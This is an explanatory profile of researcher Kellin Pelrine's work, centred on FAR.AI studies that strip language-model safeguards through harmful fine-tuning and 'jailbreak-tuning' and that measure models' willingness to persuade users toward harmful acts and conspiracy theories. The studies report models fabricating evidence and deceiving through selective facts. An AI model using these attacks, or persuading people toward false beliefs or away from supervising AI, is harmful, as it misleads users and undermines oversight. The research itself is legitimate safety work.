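The difference of 10.5 percentage points on the final test is large for at most 40 minutes of conversation, and it is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.001). It is also surprising, because GPT-4o was not good at the test. It answered 59 per cent of the first test's questions correctly when given written descriptions of the diagrams, and 49 per cent when given the diagrams themselves. The researchers had told students to treat it as a fallible "peer" that could get up to 40 per cent of questions wrong. They found early signs that students improved whether or not it was correct, perhaps because arguing with it made them think.

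The trial had no group that discussed the same mistakes with another student or a teacher, so it can't show that the AI peer was better than either. It also can't show whether the improvement lasted, because the final test came right after the conversations. Weijers and colleagues left out 24 students who failed an attention check or hurried through the final test. In later persuasion experiments at FAR.AI, Pelrine examined the danger that similar conversations could spread false beliefs.

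### A simulated social network

Pelrine and a team at several institutions built a simulated social network, with language models as its users, because researchers can't ethically release a propaganda campaign on a real one to study its effects. They first presented the simulation at workshops in December 2024, according to Godbout in *Current Research*. In SandboxSocial, the 2025 version, the models exchange text and images on a copy of Mastodon, and data from real users helps to shape their behaviour.

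The value of such a simulation depends on whether the artificial users behave like people. BluePrint, a related project listed on Mila's page *Kellin Pelrine*, addresses this by using public posts from the social network Bluesky to test whether a model can predict a user's next action, such as a reply, a like or a repost.

### The thesis

Pelrine writes in the biography on his website, *Kellin Pelrine*, that he has led "teams of over 40 collaborators". The figure is plausible as a total, since the GPT-4 paper, the search system, the dataset guide, Veracity, the physics trial and the 2025 simulator have 43 co-authors between them, not counting Pelrine. Those 43 include his two supervisors, and they didn't all work with him at once.

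He finished his doctorate in 2025 with a thesis titled *Towards Artificial Intelligence Assistants for the Information Ecosystem*. The title fits his research, which had moved from classifying posts to building systems that find evidence and explain their verdicts to readers. Pelrine describes his aim as making AI "a transformatively positive force" on people's ability to find reliable information and build knowledge, instead of a potentially catastrophic one. Of his projects from these years, the physics trial comes closest to testing that aim, because it measured what people learned rather than how often a model was right. Rabbany gives his next position as research scientist at FAR.AI.

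## Testing language models and leading technical work at FAR.AI, 2023 to 2026

Pelrine's work at FAR.AI moved from Go programs to language models in 2023. He was still studying whether capable systems would fail when someone deliberately looked for a weakness, but the possible harm was greater. Companies were selling language models to the public and relying on training and filters to stop them from helping with harmful requests. Pelrine and his colleagues tested how easily a user could remove these safeguards. They also studied whether models would try to talk people into false or dangerous beliefs, which brought him back to the subject of his doctorate.

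### Removing safeguards

Some companies let customers fine-tune a model without giving them its parameters. A law firm might train one on its own documents. In December 2023, Pelrine and others at FAR.AI reported that fine-tuning on as few as 15 harmful examples could remove GPT-4's core safeguards. A hundred harmless examples could do the same, so a customer might remove a model's safeguards without meaning to.

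The next year he, Gleave and four co-authors studied what happens when harmful material gets into a model's training data, by accident or on purpose. They tested 23 models and found that larger ones, which are usually more capable, were more susceptible. They also found that fine-tuning removed safeguards more effectively when combined with jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards. They called this combination jailbreak-tuning. DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1 were all still vulnerable in 2025, with harmfulness scores close to 100 per cent, according to the FAR.AI newsletter *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* (2025).

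Pelrine and his co-authors wrote that, until someone finds a defence, companies and policymakers should treat the release of any model that users can fine-tune as also the release of an equally capable harmful version. A developer's safety tests offer limited reassurance, because they cover the model only as it was before anyone retrained it. The problem is worst for open-weight models, because anyone can download, run and change their parameters, and the developer can't take them back. In 2026 FAR.AI got past the safeguards of two such models, succeeding in 98 to 100 per cent of attempts on DeepSeek-V4-Pro and on up to 99.4 per cent of requests to Kimi K3.1 Pro.

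### Will a model try to persuade?

Researchers had mostly measured persuasion by its success, comparing what people believed before and after reading a message. They can't do this for the most dangerous topics, because it would be unethical to test whether a chatbot can talk a volunteer into joining a terrorist group. Having a language model play the volunteer doesn't solve this, since its stated beliefs may not change as a person's would. Also, a message that fails with one person may work on another, and a program can send it to thousands of people at little cost.

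*It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) therefore measured only whether a model tries to persuade people. Matthew Kowal of FAR.AI is the first author and Pelrine the last, a position that often goes to the senior researcher. Their co-authors included Godbout, Pelrine's former supervisor, as well as Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand, who had shown in 2024 that conversations with an AI system could weaken belief in conspiracy theories.

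Their test, the Attempt to Persuade Eval (APE), is a conversation between language models. The model under test receives a statement and an instruction to persuade a user of it. Another model plays the user, whose initial belief in the statement is at most 20 out of 100. A third model judges whether each message from the model under test is an attempt to persuade, regardless of whether the simulated user is persuaded. A separate check identifies refusals. Conversations normally last three rounds, but the main results come from the first.

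The judge gives only a yes or no. The team tried finer scales, but with 100 levels the judge kept choosing certain numbers, such as 85, regardless of how forceful the message was supposed to be. Its yes-or-no verdicts matched the majority view of three researchers 84 per cent of the time, and 77 per cent on the most harmful topics. The researchers didn't always agree with one another either. When the team gave the same conversations to five different judges, GPT-4o's measured rate of attempts on harmful topics ranged from 56 to 65 per cent, so the choice of judge doesn't change the main finding.

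APE has 600 topics in six equal groups. Two cover harmless facts and harmless opinions, such as whether cake is better than pie. The other four cover controversial views, conspiracy theories, attempts to weaken human control over AI, and plainly harmful acts such as murder and human trafficking.

Every model tried to persuade on the harmless topics, and most also did so on controversial views and conspiracy theories. The models differed more on harmful acts. GPT-4o tried to persuade the user on 59 of the 100 topics, although it refused every direct request for help with the same acts. Its safeguards were evidently much better at preventing it from helping with a crime than from encouraging one. Claude 4 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro tried to persuade in about 30 per cent of cases, while OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini nearly always refused. After jailbreak-tuning, GPT-4o tried on at least 93 per cent of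 the topics for every kind of harm.

These figures measure whether a model obeys, not how much damage it would do. They also come from tests in which models were directly told to persuade, whereas Kowal and colleagues acknowledge that a model with its own aims might build trust slowly and avoid detection. In October 2025, Pelrine and others studied unrequested persuasion and found that fine-tuning a model on persuasive writing, even about harmless subjects, could make it more likely to persuade people on controversial or harmful ones.

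### The February 2026 retest

FAR.AI gave the results to Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) says Google "quickly started work" on the problem, and the latest Gemini 2.5 was already more than 50 percentage points less willing to persuade on extreme topics than earlier versions. FAR.AI's newsletter also reported large reductions in willingness for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1.

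Google's improvement did not last. For *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (2026), Kowal, Timm and colleagues ran APE on each company's newer models. The table shows how often models attempted persuasion on the plainly harmful topics.

| Company | Model tested in 2025 | Attempts | Model in the retest | Attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o | 59% | GPT-5.1 | Near zero |
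| Anthropic | Claude 4 Opus | About 30% | Claude Opus 4.5 | Near zero |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30–35% | Gemini 3 Pro, low reasoning | About 90% |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30–35% | Gemini 3 Pro, high reasoning | About 25% |

The main finding, that Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost any request, thus depends on how much reasoning the user lets the model do before it answers. It also depends partly on two sentences in the instructions, which described the exchange as a research study and urged the model to persuade as if its life depended on it. Without them, Gemini 3 Pro's compliance rate fell, but only to 75 per cent. The smaller Gemini 3 Flash complied less often than Gemini 3 Pro, and the rates for successive Gemini Pro releases had risen and fallen over the year with no clear trend. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 stayed near zero at every reasoning level, so a company can prevent this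 behaviour.

Google's safety report on Gemini 3 Pro also showed a greater tendency to manipulate than in earlier models, but Google said it "did not see evidence" that the model was any better at manipulating people. Kowal and colleagues objected that the average odds of changing a person's belief had roughly doubled and that Google had too little data to detect a real increase. Their criticism of the test is fair, but their view that Gemini 3 Pro is most likely more effective rests on the same uncertain data.

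### Arguing for conspiracy theories

Conspiracy theories are a milder subject, so researchers can measure their effect on real people if they correct any false beliefs afterwards. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), the team behind APE compared how well language models argue for and against such theories. The first abstract, which Mila still displays, describes three preregistered experiments (the researchers filed their plans in advance) with 2,724 Americans. The revised version adds a fourth experiment, for a total of 3,996 participants, and corrects the description of the third, which was not separately preregistered.

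Participants named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. Only those who answered between 25 and 75 continued. The researchers randomly assigned each person to chat with a model that argued either for or against the theory. In every experiment but the third, the model was allowed to invent evidence. Participants wrote four or five messages on average and then rated their belief again. An automated fact-check classed 91 per cent of the theories as false.

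The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o that FAR.AI had fine-tuned to remove its safeguards. The second used the standard model, and the third used the standard model with an instruction to use only accurate and truthful arguments. The fourth randomly assigned participants to one of four newer models. The table gives the average change in belief, in points.

| Model | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it |
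|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, truthful arguments only | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

In the first two experiments, GPT-4o was about as good at spreading conspiracy theories as at countering them, and the small differences could be due to chance. OpenAI's safeguards hardly mattered, because the standard model argued for the theory in 97 per cent of the conversations where it was told to. But arguing against a theory produced more big changes of mind. In the first experiment, 16 per cent of participants in that group moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7 per cent in the group where the model argued for the theory.

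Participants also rated the model that argued for the theory higher for the strength of its arguments and for new information, and their trust in AI rose more. In one passage that pools all four experiments, the model that argued against the theories has the better ratings, but this contradicts the abstract and the results of the individual experiments and is probably an error. People who trusted AI more were easier to persuade in either direction, while those who used it often were harder to persuade. Political views made no reliable difference.

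The first of two remedies that worked was a correction. Participants who had heard the case for a theory read a notice that the AI might have used false information, then talked to a second model that rebutted the false claims one by one. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. In the second, one participant's belief that the government spreads "chemtrails" to control behaviour rose from 49 to 99, then fell to 10 after the correction. However, the correction came immediately and the second model had the whole transcript, and someone who meets a persuasive chatbot outside a study is unlikely to get such help. Because the researchers corrected everyone they had misled, the study also can't show how long the false beliefs would have lasted.

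The second remedy, an instruction to be truthful, cut the model's success in promoting theories by roughly two-thirds and hardly changed its success in countering them. The share of false claims in its arguments for the theories fell from 22.8 to 5.9 per cent. In about 15 per cent of these conversations the model failed to argue for the theory, and often argued against the theory instead once it began to set out the facts. When it did argue for the theory, it kept 64 per cent of the standard model's effect, mostly by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out context, a kind of deception that checking individual claims would not catch.

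The truthfulness result is somewhat less secure than the others because it compares people from different experiments. Participants in the third averaged 48 years old, compared with 59 in the second. But age was not reliably linked to susceptibility, and the gap between the two groups within the third experiment is large. All four experiments excluded firm believers and firm sceptics, so they can't show whether a chatbot could persuade someone who rejects a theory outright.

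The fourth experiment also provides newer evidence on willingness. Claude Opus 4.6 argued for the conspiracy theory in 97 per cent of the conversations where it was told to, Grok 4 in 94 per cent and Gemini 3 Pro in 88 per cent. A company's progress on violent topics evidently need not extend to conspiracy theories. Even in the February retest, Claude Opus 4.5 had refused only 15 to 20 per cent of requests about them. GPT-5.2 complied only 21 per cent of the time and usually argued against the theory instead, so belief in the theory fell by 14 points among the people it was supposed to persuade. About 41 per cent of Claude's claims in favour of the theories were false, compared with 82 per cent of Grok's, yet the two raised belief by similar amounts.

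Participants in this experiment also wrote a social media post before and after the conversation and rated how likely they would be to share it. The share willing to post in favour of their theory fell by 23.9 percentage points after they heard the case against it. Hearing the case for it raised that share by less than 9 points with any model, and none of the increases was statistically significant. People may be more careful about what they say in public than about what they believe. However, participants never published the posts, so this is evidence about intentions.

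### Effects on the companies' models

FAR.AI credits Pelrine's teams with findings that led to stronger safeguards in ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent*, a July 2025 safety report on a version of ChatGPT that can use websites and other tools, confirms that FAR.AI tested the product for 40 hours over two weeks. FAR.AI found three partial vulnerabilities, which got past some but not all layers of the defences against biological misuse. It still judged the product more resistant than other models it had tested in a comparable way. OpenAI describes fixing problems that other testers found, including seven attacks from the UK AI Security Institute, but doesn't mention any change it made because of FAR.AI's findings.

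FAR.AI makes a stronger claim about GPT-5, reporting in *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* that its testers bypassed all the safeguards that operate during a conversation and that OpenAI dealt with the weakness before release. It also says it worked with Anthropic on weaknesses in Claude Opus 4. These accounts are plausible, since companies do give outside testers early access, but they come from FAR.AI itself, as does the account of Google's response to APE. Later results for Gemini 3 Pro suggest that any benefit from Google's response was temporary.

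### Head of Technology, Frontier Safety

Pelrine was a research scientist at FAR.AI while finishing his doctorate, according to an older profile by Schmidt Sciences. FAR.AI's page about itself, *FAR.AI is an AI security research and adoption non-profit*, lists him among its leadership with his current title, but it is unclear when he received it. *Meet the people behind FAR.AI* lists him among the technical staff. He had senior responsibilities by 2026, when FAR.AI advertised for a *Jailbreaking Lead (Red Team)* who would report to him.

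He leads the technical work of the Frontier Safety Division. That work began with red-teaming, or deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses before others do, and is expanding into broader testing and developing safeguards. As part of this work, FAR.AI leads a consortium that is building tests of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks for the EU AI Office. In July 2026, FAR.AI launched a public leaderboard that compares leading models under identical conditions. The safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held, while FAR.AI broke those of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each.

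Pelrine also has a grant from Schmidt Sciences' Science of Trustworthy AI program for FAR.AI to assess the risks of deception and disinformation by AI and develop ways to reduce them. The funder's profile doesn't give the amount or date, but FAR.AI already listed Schmidt Sciences among its supporters in 2025.

In a newer profile for Schmidt Sciences, Pelrine groups the risks his teams work on under misuse, misalignment (AI systems pursuing aims their developers did not intend) and loss of control. He names red-teaming, open-weight safety and persuasion among the main areas of work. Persuasion may be relevant to all three, since a system that can change people's minds could also talk them out of supervising it. In September 2026 FAR.AI published a study of that danger, with a focus on the companies developing the most advanced AI.
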